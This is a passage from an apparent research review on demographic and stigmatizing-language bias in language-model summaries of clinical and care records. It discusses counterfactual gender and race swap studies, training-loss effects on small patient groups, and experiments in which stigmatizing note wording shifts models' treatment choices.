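*Bias in Language Models* (2024) calls a word score an intrinsic measure because it describes the model itself. An extrinsic measure looks for bias in a particular task, such as summarizing. The paper cites *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), which introduced this contrast and compared a common intrinsic score with bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to and in detecting hate speech. The 2020 paper recommends testing each application directly instead of relying on the intrinsic score.

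A later re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), made both kinds of test measure the same bias. The intrinsic scores then correlated moderately to strongly with bias in the pronoun task, but still had almost no correlation with bias in hate speech detection. These studies used older models and did not test summaries, but they make it risky to assume that a biased word score means a biased summary.

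The ClinicalBERT tests may also be a poor guide to summarizing, because ClinicalBERT fills in blanks and does not write summaries. A summarizer works from the whole note, so if the note says that a patient "reports" pain, that wording can outweigh the model's learned associations. The tests also name the patient's race in every sentence, while Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found race mentioned in only 4.3% of their MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Learned associations probably matter most when the model has to choose its own words, such as when it rewrites "did not take" a tablet as either "declined" or "refused".

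### Clinicians' summaries as training targets

A fine-tuned summarizer learns to predict the clinician's summary word by word, so it also learns to omit what clinicians omit. Adams and colleagues cite a review in which 65% of discharge summaries did not mention test results that were still pending. Between 2% and 43% lacked follow-up plans, and between 2% and 40% lacked the patient's medications. In the invented porphyria case, the doctor was still waiting for a urine result. A model trained on summaries like these would learn to leave out most such results.

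Adams and colleagues also found that a medical concept was more likely to reach the clinician's summary if it appeared often in the notes, so a rare disease that appears only once is less likely to be included.

Clinicians' summaries also contain statements that the notes don't support. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) compared hospital-course summaries in MIMIC-III with all the notes written earlier in each stay. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and other medical items in the summaries could be found in the notes. Software classified 59% of the sentences as unsupported, but it rejected any sentence that contained even one item missing from the notes or whose wording was too different from theirs. It rejected one for saying that the removal of a chest tube had gone "without complications".

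That statement was probably true, since the clinician who wrote it may have known things that no available note recorded, but the model has only the notes. If it learns to add "without complications" because clinicians often do, the phrase is a guess based on what usually happens, and it may be wrong more often for patients whose illness takes an unusual course.

Better training summaries can reduce the problem. In the 2022 study, a model rewrote unsupported sentences to match the notes, and summarizers trained on the revised versions were more faithful. Larger models do not avoid the problem on their own. In *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) fine-tuned two open models, Mistral and Zephyr, on about 167,000 admissions, and both were highly prone to including medical items that were not in the notes.

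None of this work compared patient groups, but the content of clinicians' summaries may differ between groups. For *Analysis of Race, Sex, and Language Proficiency Disparities in Documented Medical Decisions*, Amiri, Vakil and colleagues (2024) had experts mark all 56,759 medical decisions in 451 MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Summaries for patients proficient in English recorded more decisions in almost every category. The difference was significant for decisions that define the patient's problem in several disease areas, including circulatory and metabolic disease. The researchers can't tell whether clinicians made fewer decisions for the other patients or just wrote fewer down.

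Amiri and colleagues found no significant difference by race or sex. This is weak evidence that none exists, because 77% of the patients were White and only about 100 belonged to any other racial group.

Training rewards a model for predicting stigmatizing language where clinicians' summaries contain it. If clinicians use such language more often for Black patients, as the large studies of notes suggest, a model that reproduces the pattern will score better than one that describes everyone neutrally.

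### Why small groups count for little

Training adjusts a model to make its total loss as small as possible. For each word of the clinician's summary, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word. A probability of about 37% gives a loss of 1.0, and about 22% gives 1.5. The summarizer that Liu and colleagues built uses this standard measure.

The average loss is the sum of each group's share of the data multiplied by that group's loss:

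average loss = (share of group A × loss of group A) + (share of group B × loss of group B) + …

Suppose a model has an average loss of 1.5 on a group that makes up 2% of the records, and 1.0 on everyone else. The overall average is then 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × 1.0 = 1.01. Closing the gap would lower it only to 1.00, and reducing everyone else's loss by 1% would lower it almost as much. For a disease that affects one patient in 2,000, the same gap would add only 0.00025 to the average.

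The calculation shows that training puts little pressure on the model to fix a problem that affects only a small group, and that a developer who watches only the average could easily miss the problem. Because the loss covers every word of every summary, each group's share is its share of the words, and a group with shorter summaries counts for even less. A model can still do well on small groups, since much of what it learns from other patients will also help with them, and training does not have to make one group worse to make another better.

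Developers can give a small group's records more weight, but if the training data contain only one patient with porphyria, this has the same effect as repeating that patient's records. A lower loss isn't always better, because if clinicians often call a group "noncompliant", a model can lower its loss for that group by learning to do the same.

### Synthetic records

Developers can also train models on synthetic records, which a language model invents, to protect privacy or supply examples that real data lack. These records can have their own biases. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, had seven open models write 140,000 patient records, 1,000 per model for each of 20 diseases. They then compared the patients' gender and race with published US figures.

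The models often exaggerated real differences. About 76% of Americans with multiple sclerosis are women, but women made up 97.3% of the multiple sclerosis patients that Qwen-14B generated. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, the models mostly generated male patients. Llama 2 13B's hypertension patients were 95.7% male, compared with 52.2% in reality. Its patients with Huntington disease, a rare inherited brain disorder that affects men and women equally, were 91.1% male.

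The racial skew was less consistent. Qwen-14B made 92.6% of its sarcoidosis patients Black, compared with about 33% in reality, but results for other models and diseases skewed White. Hispanic patients were underrepresented by an average of 12 percentage points. The researchers also say that Asian patients were underrepresented, but the average difference was under one point and varied widely.

Larger models tended to have larger gender imbalances, although the trend was not statistically significant. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. The prompts asked for a patient with a given disease without specifying gender or race, so the models may have repeatedly described the most typical patient. A developer could probably avoid much of the imbalance by specifying the mix of patients in advance.

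Unless corrected, the imbalance makes the problem with average loss worse. In the Llama 2 records, women would make up 4% of patients with hypertension instead of 48%, so a summarizer's mistakes about them would barely affect its training. Correcting the proportions would not fix unrealistic wording, such as "no visible signs of homelessness" in the notes ChatGPT invented for Harris and colleagues.

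### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Hidden clues to a patient's group affect both fine-tuned and prompted models, because the clues are in the note the model reads. The flaws of clinicians' summaries mainly affect fine-tuned models. A prompted model has not been trained on a particular hospital's summaries, so it would not learn that hospital's habit of omitting pending results unless the prompt included one of the hospital's summaries as an example. Adam and colleagues' simulation also applies most directly to models trained on a hospital's own decisions.

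The loss calculation also applies to prompted models, but during their original training, where rare diseases are a small share of the text. Medical literature partly makes up for this scarcity.

Prompted models get their associations mostly from general text. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, cite a study in which 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients GPT-4 invented were female, compared with about 66% of real patients. They found a similar imbalance for other diseases in OLMo-7B, an open model, and located a layer that encodes the patient's gender. By changing the numbers in that layer, they could make every invented patient male. Changing the encoded gender also affected the model's answers about whether real patients were at risk of depression. A general model fine-tuned on a hospital's notes may keep these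 associations and add those in the notes.

Ahsan and Wallace looked for representations of race in Google's Gemma 2 models, which had no extra training on clinical notes. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature responded to "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. In the larger model, this feature alone predicted whether a patient was Black or White with an AUC of 0.72.

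The researchers then strengthened the feature while the models read 500 hospital courses, and asked whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason, so a clinician who asked such a model to justify its answer might not learn that race had influenced it.

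The 51 and 80 points probably overstate the effect of race. The feature also responds to violence, so strengthening it may have suggested violence directly. The researchers chose how much to strengthen it based partly on how many "yes" answers resulted.

When the smaller model invented patients who abused cocaine, 88% were Black. The share fell to 64% when the prompt told the model to avoid stereotypes, and to 46% when the researchers turned the feature off. But turning it off did not reliably reduce bias when the models worked from patients' notes, as a summarizer must.

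## Summaries of the same record with the patient's gender or race changed

Researchers use counterfactual tests to look for bias in a model's summaries rather than in its word associations or internal features. They give the model two versions of one record that differ only in the patient's gender or race, then compare the summaries. Because the facts of the case are the same, a consistent difference between the summaries comes from the model.

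In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) changed the patient's gender in real care records from London and compared the models' summaries. Researchers who vary race have mostly studied other kinds of writing, such as discharge instructions and invented case reports.

### How the test works

A counterfactual test usually has five steps:

1. Select records, leaving out any that would make no sense after the change, such as a pregnancy in a man.
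2. Make a second version of each record that changes the attribute and nothing else.
3. Check that the two versions otherwise match.
4. Run the model on each version separately, with the same instructions.
5. Compare the outputs across many pairs, because a model can write two different summaries of an identical record.

Changing the patient's gender in a record takes care because signs of gender appear throughout the text. For *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of triage recommendations, a model swapped every pronoun, replaced "wife" with "husband" and changed shorthand such as "28F" to "28M". The main swap in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes both the patient's first name and gender. Other versions change only the gender, or replace the name with another from the same gender and race, to show how much of any effect comes from the name itself.

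Many of these studies rely on a definition of fairness by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

This must hold for every possible output y and every other value a′ of the attribute. A is the attribute, such as gender, and a is its actual value for the person. X is everything else on record about the person, and U is the unobserved background factors. Ŷ is the model's output. A←a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and working out what would follow. For a woman, the left side is the chance of a particular output as she is, and the right side is the chance of the same output if she had been a man.

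To calculate the right side, a researcher estimates the unobserved factors from what is known about the person, changes the attribute, and recalculates everything the attribute affects. The definition differs from a simple text swap because it requires this recalculation. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the attribute does not cause.

One of their examples is a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of a certain race also prefer red cars, so they pay more even though they have no more accidents than anyone else. If an auditor changed only the race on the application form, the price would stay the same and the test would miss the unfairness. Under the full definition, the car's color changes too, which reveals the unfair price.

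In a text swap, researchers usually change only the patient's gender or race. The two summaries nearly always differ in some of their words, so researchers look for patterns across many pairs, such as a more negative tone or a topic that is repeatedly left out for one group.

### Gender in London care records

Rickman used records of older people who received social care from a London council between 2010 and 2020. Social workers assessing someone's needs write a short portrait of the person's situation, including diagnoses, mobility and existing help. Of 3,046 people, 2,030 had a portrait of at least 200 words. Rickman removed near-duplicates and portraits of more than 500 words, which were too long for the available computer. Rickman also removed portraits that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, such as a past mastectomy, because changing the person's gender would not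 leave a comparable situation.

Llama 3, an open model from Meta, corrected the spelling and punctuation in each remaining portrait, then rewrote the corrected copy with the gender swapped. Software compared the two versions, and Rickman kept a pair only if both had the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, ignoring gendered words and very common ones such as "the". This left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The check would catch a dropped sentence or an added detail, but it doesn't prove that the wording is otherwise identical.

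Four open models then summarized both versions. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma, with 7 billion, were from 2024. Meta's BART and Google's T5, both from 2019, served as a benchmark. Each model was run at six length settings, from a 50-token limit to no limit, which produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

Rickman first used sentiment analysis, software that scores how positive or negative a text is, to compare the tone of the summaries. To check the software, Rickman ran three tools on the male and female versions of the original portraits, which should have scored the same. Rickman rejected a tool based on DistilBERT, a small language model, because it scored the two versions differently and so could have shown a gender gap in summaries that had none. The two tools that passed were SiEBERT, which labels a sentence as positive or negative, and Regard, which gives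 a score from 0 to 1 and was built to detect demographic bias.

Even these two tools' scores barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement. As summaries got longer, Regard's scores became more positive and SiEBERT's more negative. Tone is also hard to interpret in a care record. A sentence about a man's dementia and falls is negative because his situation is bad, and leaving it out would make his summary more positive but less useful.

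The other measures are easier to interpret. Rickman listed terms for physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective language, such as "dirty" or "rude", and counted how often each model used them for men and for women. For individual words, Rickman counted a gender difference only if it passed two statistical tests, one of which adjusted for the record each summary came from.

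Llama 3 showed no clear difference between men and women on any of these measures, but Gemma did on most of them:

| Terms counted | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

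Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. It also described men's needs more directly. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. "Despite" appeared more for women (753 times, compared with 478 for men), often in statements that a woman was managing despite her illness.

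One pair of summaries describes an 84-year-old who lives alone. Gemma wrote that the man has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It mentioned none of this for the woman, and wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A social worker who read only the woman's summary would probably see no urgent need for help. In another pair, Gemma listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but referred to the same conditions in the woman only as "subsequent health complications".

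Many of the differences come from how Gemma opened its summaries. It used the word "text" 5,042 times in summaries about women and 2,726 times in those about men, because it more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Describing the document takes up space in a short summary, which may be one reason the summaries mention fewer of the women's illnesses.

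A diagnosis that appears only in the man's summary could be one that Gemma left out for the woman or made up for the man. Rickman searched the records and all the summaries for 54 medical terms. The four models had about 1.6 million chances to add a term that was not in the record, and they did so only 18 times, 11 of them for women. So most of the diagnoses that appear only in the man's summary were left out of the woman's. The search doesn't show where a word like "complex" came from, because it is a judgment rather than a diagnosis, so Gemma may have added it for some of the men.

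The 2019 models' summaries differed less consistently between women and men, but some were more openly unfair. BART's summary for one woman included the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but its summary of the same record for a man left this out. T5 described a man as "reluctant to accept" a skin cream, but its summary for the woman in the same case used the phrases "refuses care" and "verbally and physically abusive". "Unwise" appeared only 12 times for women and 5 times for men in BART's summaries, too few to rule out chance. Rickman points out that a single sentence like this could still affect one person's care.

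### How far the Gemma result goes

The average differences are small. On a scale from 0 to 1, women's summaries scored 0.007 higher than men's on Regard and 0.042 higher on SiEBERT, where the difference means roughly four more sentences in every hundred counted as positive. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, averaging about 4.1 physical-health terms for men and 3.9 for women, or one term fewer in every five or six women's summaries. Averages can hide a few large differences, though, and term counts don't reflect that omitting a fracture matters more than omitting a synonym.

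The difference in Gemma's use of "disabled", 18 times for men and once for women, is weaker evidence than it appears. Gemma summarized each record six times, so a few records could account for all 18 uses. BART did the opposite, using the word 18 times for women and never for men. The differences in "complex", "unable" and the opening sentences are based on many more cases.

The tests on the four topics also treat every word as independent evidence, although the words come from repeated summaries of the same 617 records. This makes the topic differences look more certain than they are. Still, several measures show differences in the same direction. Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 invented case notes, where Gemma again mentioned health more often for men and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference.

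Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary that plays down a woman's illnesses could lead to less help for her. That would be allocational harm, but the study did not test whether social workers who read the summaries would make different decisions. An assessor normally meets the person too, but Rickman expects the meeting to correct only part of a false impression.

The portraits were much shorter than a hospital file. Rickman sees no compelling reason to think that length alone would change the gendered language. This may be too confident. Most of the missing diagnoses had been left out, and a model summarizing all the notes from a hospital stay leaves out far more than one summarizing 500 words. The gap could be larger in long records, or smaller if serious diagnoses appear so often that the model always keeps them.

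The models tested are also old. Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* reports Google's reply that the study tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already current. Nobody seems to have published a retest of later Gemma models on these records. The London School of Economics' announcement of the study, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), says that over half of England's councils use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models they use. Some may use a model like Llama 3, which showed no gap in this study, and others a model that nobody has tested.

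### Race in reports, instructions and notes

No study seems to have changed the patient's race in real notes and compared the summaries, as Rickman's did with gender. The closest studies had models write other kinds of clinical text, and their results conflict.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write full medical reports on 200 patients from recently published case reports, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. A model extracted each patient's condition before treatment, deleted any mention of race, and inserted "Asian", "Black", "Hispanic" or "white". From this short profile, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a nine-part report with a history, test results, a treatment plan, an outcome, a cost and a length of stay.

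Three members of the team read the reports and compared the versions. For GPT-3.5, they found bias in how the model restated the patient's information in 16 of the 200 cases, and marked differences in diagnosis in 21. The model invented a safari in South Africa for Black male patients. Given identical conditions, it diagnosed HIV in a Black patient, tuberculosis in an Asian patient and a cyst in a white patient.

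GPT-3.5 also projected a higher cost for the white version than for the Black version in 59% of comparisons, and a longer hospital stay in 58.5%. GPT-4's cost projections were more even, but it still tended to predict longer stays for white patients. In a separate test on 200 patients who had all died, GPT-3.5 predicted death for 56.9% of the white versions and 61.3% of the Black versions. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so this gap could be due to chance.

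Only the part of each report that restates the patient information resembles a summary. The model had to invent the rest, because the prompt asked for test results and outcomes that the profile did not contain. Inventing a history leaves more room for stereotypes than condensing an existing one. Each reader also reviewed only a third of the reports, so the counts of 16 and 21 depend on individual judgment. The model's settings encouraged varied answers, so some of the diagnoses might have differed even between two reports on the same version of a profile.

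*Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models* (Hanna, Wakene and colleagues, 2025) used 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV, each reduced to a table containing only demographics, main diagnosis and whether the HIV was under control. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B wrote discharge instructions for each encounter four times, with the patient labeled as African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White.

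The researchers compared tone, subjectivity, reading level, word frequency and the number of named entities, such as people, places and organizations. Only GPT-4's entity counts differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.047), and no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is reassuring about the overall style of the instructions, but less so about their content. Hanna and colleagues compared at most the 50 most frequent words for each model. Such a list would leave out a word as rare as "disabled" was in Gemma's summaries, or "noncompliant" if a model used it for a few patients. The tests also compared the four groups as a whole instead of matching each patient's four versions, which makes small differences harder to detect. The researchers warn that they could have missed some because they had only 100 encounters.

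A better test would examine notes in which the model has to describe the patient. *Benchmark to Audit LLM Generated Clinical Notes for Disparities* proposes a dataset and methods for finding equity-related harms in AI-written SOAP notes, which record what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination and tests show (objective), the clinician's assessment and the plan. The subjective part is where a doctor would write that a patient "insists" on something, so a model's choice of words matters more there than in standard advice about taking tablets.

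### Newer models and pain decisions

Evidence on newer models comes mainly from tests of the decisions they make. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in November 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Beam, an open model released the month before. The models read descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. Most of the study's evidence comes from 50 cases written by a clinician. The researchers varied the patient in each case across four races and two sexes, either stated outright or implied by a name, and compared every version with the one about a White man.

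None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the clinician-written cases, average pain ratings differed by no more than 0.17 points. When the researchers corrected for each model separately, six differences remained, and in all six the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the White man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often. The estimates for opioid offers are less precise, and differences of up to about 16 percentage points remain possible.

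The panel included Gemma 3, a later generation of the model that Rickman tested, and none of its differences by race or sex remained significant after correction. That suggests some progress, but it does not show whether Gemma 3 would write equal summaries, because summarizing involves many small choices about what to keep and how to say it, while a pain rating is a single number. The models also wrote a one-sentence explanation for each decision, which is closer to a clinical note, but the researchers did not analyze these explanations.

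Other decisions may be less stable. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage ratings, depending on the model. Some of those ratings would have changed on a second run even if the gender had stayed the same.

### What changing a patient's race can mean

Pronouns reveal a patient's gender in almost every sentence of a note, but Ahsan and Wallace found that clinicians rarely state race. A race swap therefore often means adding a label to a note that would normally have none. Developers train models to respond carefully to race, so an explicit label may make a model behave more cautiously than it does on ordinary notes.

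An added line can also change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to race. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a line with the patient's age, race and sex before 150 medical exam questions. Across six models, 20.3% of the answers differed from those to the original questions, which had no such line. But if a question did not open with the patient's age, the line gave it as 45, even when the patient was a newborn. The 20.3% therefore combines the effect of race with the effects of sex, a wrong age and extra text.

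Names can indicate a patient's race and sex without an explicit label, but a model may react to a particular name. In the pain study, when only names indicated race and sex, Gemma 3 at first seemed to rate almost everyone's pain slightly higher than a White man's. Most of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. On average, the other groups scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.01 higher than Todd Walsh. With a single name per group, the researchers could have mistaken a reaction to Greg Baker for a racial difference. Young and Matthews also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in different ways.

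A larger problem is that race is tied to many other things in a patient's life. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Because of segregated housing, race affects where people live, and police make more arrests in neighborhoods they patrol more heavily. Changing only a resident's race in the record does not change the neighborhood or the arrests.

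If a researcher changes "Black" to "White" in a medical record, the record still shows the patient's neighborhood, her clinic, her sickle cell disease and which tests her doctors didn't order. Adam and colleagues showed that models can often predict race from such details after every explicit mention is removed. A summarizer that responds to these clues would treat both versions alike, so it could pass the swap test and still write worse summaries for real Black patients.

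The alternative is to change related details too, but it is unclear where to stop. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a researcher must first choose which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the real world. A White version of the patient might live elsewhere and have better insurance. She would be much less likely to have sickle cell disease, but removing that diagnosis should change the summary. If she would also have received stronger pain relief, the researcher has to change the medication list too, and an accurate summary would reflect that change.

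Swapping just the gender or race label tests only whether the model reacts to that word. No single version of the swap is the correct one, so researchers could add versions that also change the neighborhood or the insurance and report each result separately, as some experiments on housing and income already do. The method hardly works for a rare disease, because the diagnosis is one of the facts the summary should report.

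Changing the patient's gender has some of these problems too. Rickman had to leave out records that mention domestic violence or a mastectomy, where a woman's gender may matter most to her care.

A swap also keeps the clinician's wording. Suppose a doctor writes "insists" about a Black patient but would have written "reports" about a White one. Both versions of the record then contain "insists", so a summarizer that copies the word into both summaries passes the test even though it repeats the doctor's bias.

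## How models respond to stigmatizing wording, and what AI scribes write

Researchers test how words such as "insists" affect readers by changing the wording of a clinical note while keeping the patient the same. They did this first with doctors in training, and in 2026 with language models.

### Doctors in training

In *Do Words Matter* (2018), Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues gave 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Words Matter* (2018) prints some of the paired sentences. In the neutral note, he spent the afternoon "with friends" and his girlfriend is by his side. In the other, he was "hanging out with friends outside McDonald's" and his girlfriend is lying on the bed with her shoes on, asking for a bus token.

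Trainees who read the stigmatizing note viewed the patient more negatively. The residents among them also chose his treatment, and they treated his pain less aggressively. Even trainees who recognized the language as stigmatizing tended to react this way.

The study used a single invented patient at one medical center, and only 54% of the people invited took part. But Goddu and colleagues assigned the notes at random, so the wording very probably caused the difference.

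### Nine models and four invented patients

In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), Huang, Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The models read notes about a man or woman with one of four conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) from alcohol, or widespread pain that the patient believes is fibromyalgia. Two of the 2018 researchers wrote the cases, and the sickle cell note reuses much of the note from the 2018 study, including the bus token.

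Each neutral note had 21 possible stigmatizing substitutions: seven that expressed doubt, seven that blamed the patient and seven that disparaged the patient. The researchers made versions with 1, 4, 7, 14 or all 21 substitutions of mixed types, and others with 1, 4 or 7 of a single type. With the neutral note, that gave 15 texts per condition. They varied the patient's name, age, gender and race to produce 128 variants of each text. The sickle cell patient was always Black, so they varied sexual orientation instead of race for that condition.

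After reading a note, the model chose one of four treatment options. The least intensive scored 0, the two in the middle 50 each, and the most intensive 100:

| Condition | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity with knee pain | Continue the current plan | MRI scan, or referral to a surgeon | Both |
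| Cirrhosis | Stress the importance of adherence | Also admit to hospital to remove fluid, or also refer for transplant evaluation | All three |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of adherence | Also offer the drug pregabalin, or also complete forms for workplace adjustments | All three |

The models also filled in a ten-question scale designed to measure clinicians' attitudes toward a patient. It covers how much the clinician likes and respects the patient, whether the patient is frustrating, and how likely the patient is to exaggerate discomfort, ignore medical advice or abuse drugs. A higher score means a more favorable attitude.

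All nine models moved toward less intensive treatment when the note was stigmatizing, though some barely changed for certain conditions. A single stigmatizing sentence produced a statistically significant shift, and adding more made the shift larger. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment score most. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed the most and GLM-5 the least.

Treatment dropped most in the fibromyalgia case and least in the sickle cell case. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because no laboratory test confirms fibromyalgia, so the model has little evidence besides the patient's account. Attitude scores fell for every model and every condition, most sharply for sickle cell disease.

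The wording had a much larger effect than the patient's stated name, age, gender or race. This fits Young and Matthews's results on pain decisions. But the comparison is uneven, because a race label is one word, while 21 substitutions rewrite much of the note, and many of them bear directly on the decision.

### Are the clinical facts really the same?

Vital signs and laboratory results are identical in the two versions of each note, but some other facts differ. The neutral sickle cell note lists 8 to 10 pain crises a year, while the stigmatizing one has only "in our ED frequently". A patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the neutral version "frequently overuses" it in the stigmatizing one. In the neutral cirrhosis note, the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, while in the stigmatizing version he "claims" this. Doctors often consider recent drinking when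 deciding whether to refer someone for a transplant.

Part of the shift could therefore be a reasonable response to vaguer or less certain information. But the clinician's doubt may be unfounded, and the model has no way to check, so the shift can still disadvantage a patient who really has been sober for 18 months.

A lower score also doesn't always mean worse care. The sickle cell patient is asleep but easy to wake, and he isn't keeping his oxygen mask on. Four milligrams of hydromorphone is a large dose. It may be right for him because he already takes strong opioids every day, but a cautious doctor could choose less. Likewise, not everyone with a sore knee needs both a scan and a consultation with a surgeon.

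The attitude scores are harder to interpret. If a note calls a patient "noncompliant" and the model then rates him as likely to ignore medical advice, it may just be repeating the note. A questionnaire can't show that the model's internal representation of the patient has deteriorated, which is how Huang and colleagues interpret the falling scores.

The evidence comes from only four invented patients, and the 128 variants of each text are nearly identical, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the results are. Still, the effect went in the same direction in nine models, which is hard to explain by chance. In the main experiment, the researchers turned reasoning off or, where that wasn't possible, set it to the lowest level. Models may do better when they reason first, and the researchers tested reasoning as one of their remedies.

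### Longer reasoning and rewritten notes

For each condition, Huang and colleagues tested two remedies on the model that had shown the largest treatment shift: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama 4 for fibromyalgia.

The first was to raise the model's reasoning setting, which made the shift smaller but did not remove it. This helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases rose, and for the cirrhosis patient almost none of the benefit remained at the highest counts.

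The second remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then decide from the rewritten note. The instructions defined doubt, blame and disparagement, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. Rewriting helped less than longer reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

The researchers conclude that models have trouble identifying stigmatizing language even though it influences them. That may be right, but a faithful rewrite also can't restore what the clinician left out. The stigmatizing sickle cell note records that the patient "no-showed" and omits the reason given in the neutral note, that he had difficulty getting to the appointment. A model can change "no-showed" to "missed" but isn't allowed to supply the reason, so even a perfect rewrite would leave him looking less reliable than he does in the neutral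 note. Asking a clinician to rewrite the same notes under the same rules would show how much of the failure is the model's.

The rewriting prompt also contained definitions but no examples. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased* (2026) reports that examples of stigmatizing language improved detection in every model the researchers tested. Examples might therefore improve rewriting too, so it would be premature to give up on prompting after one attempt.

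### Do summaries repeat the wording?

The Johns Hopkins experiment measured the decisions models made from the note itself, so it doesn't show whether a summarizer would copy "claims" or "noncompliant" into a summary. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* warns that AI-written summaries may perpetuate such language, but this warning is not a measured result.

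No published study appears to have measured how often stigmatizing wording passes from notes into summaries. The closest is *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which tested a rating form for AI-written summaries at the University of Wisconsin. GPT-4o and two smaller open models summarized three to five earlier notes for each patient. Physicians then rated the summaries and recorded whether the notes and the summary contained stigmatizing language.

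The raters all agreed about the notes 61% of the time and about the summaries 87% of the time. These figures don't measure how much stigmatizing language there was. Agreement may have been higher for the summaries because most contained no stigmatizing language, which makes agreement easier. But the summaries were also much shorter, typically about 330 words compared with nearly 3,000 for the notes, so there was less to disagree about.

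The paper did not report a carry-over rate, and any such rate would have been a poor guide to normal use because the researchers instructed the models to make deliberate mistakes in many of the summaries. The 61% figure is still useful because it shows that raters often disagreed about whether a note contained biased language, even though they had received training and a guide to it. Anyone measuring carry-over will first have to define biased language.

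So far we can only infer that stigmatizing wording carries over from notes into summaries, but the inference is reasonable because Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci found planted diagnoses in summaries. A summary a tenth as long as its source will probably drop most of the stigmatizing phrases, as it drops most of the other text. But keeping just one could matter if a single sentence is enough to change a decision.

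The test would be fairly easy to run because Huang and colleagues have published their paired notes. Another team could have models summarize both versions and count how many of the 21 phrases remain in the summaries. They could then give the summaries to a second model, or to doctors, and see whether the treatment still differs between the two versions.

### Scribe drafts and final notes

An AI scribe drafts from a conversation, and few clinicians would call a patient a "poor historian" to her face, so its drafts might be expected to contain less stigmatizing language than the notes clinicians sign. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at the outpatient clinics of the University of California, Irvine, which tried two commercial scribes between late 2023 and mid-2025.

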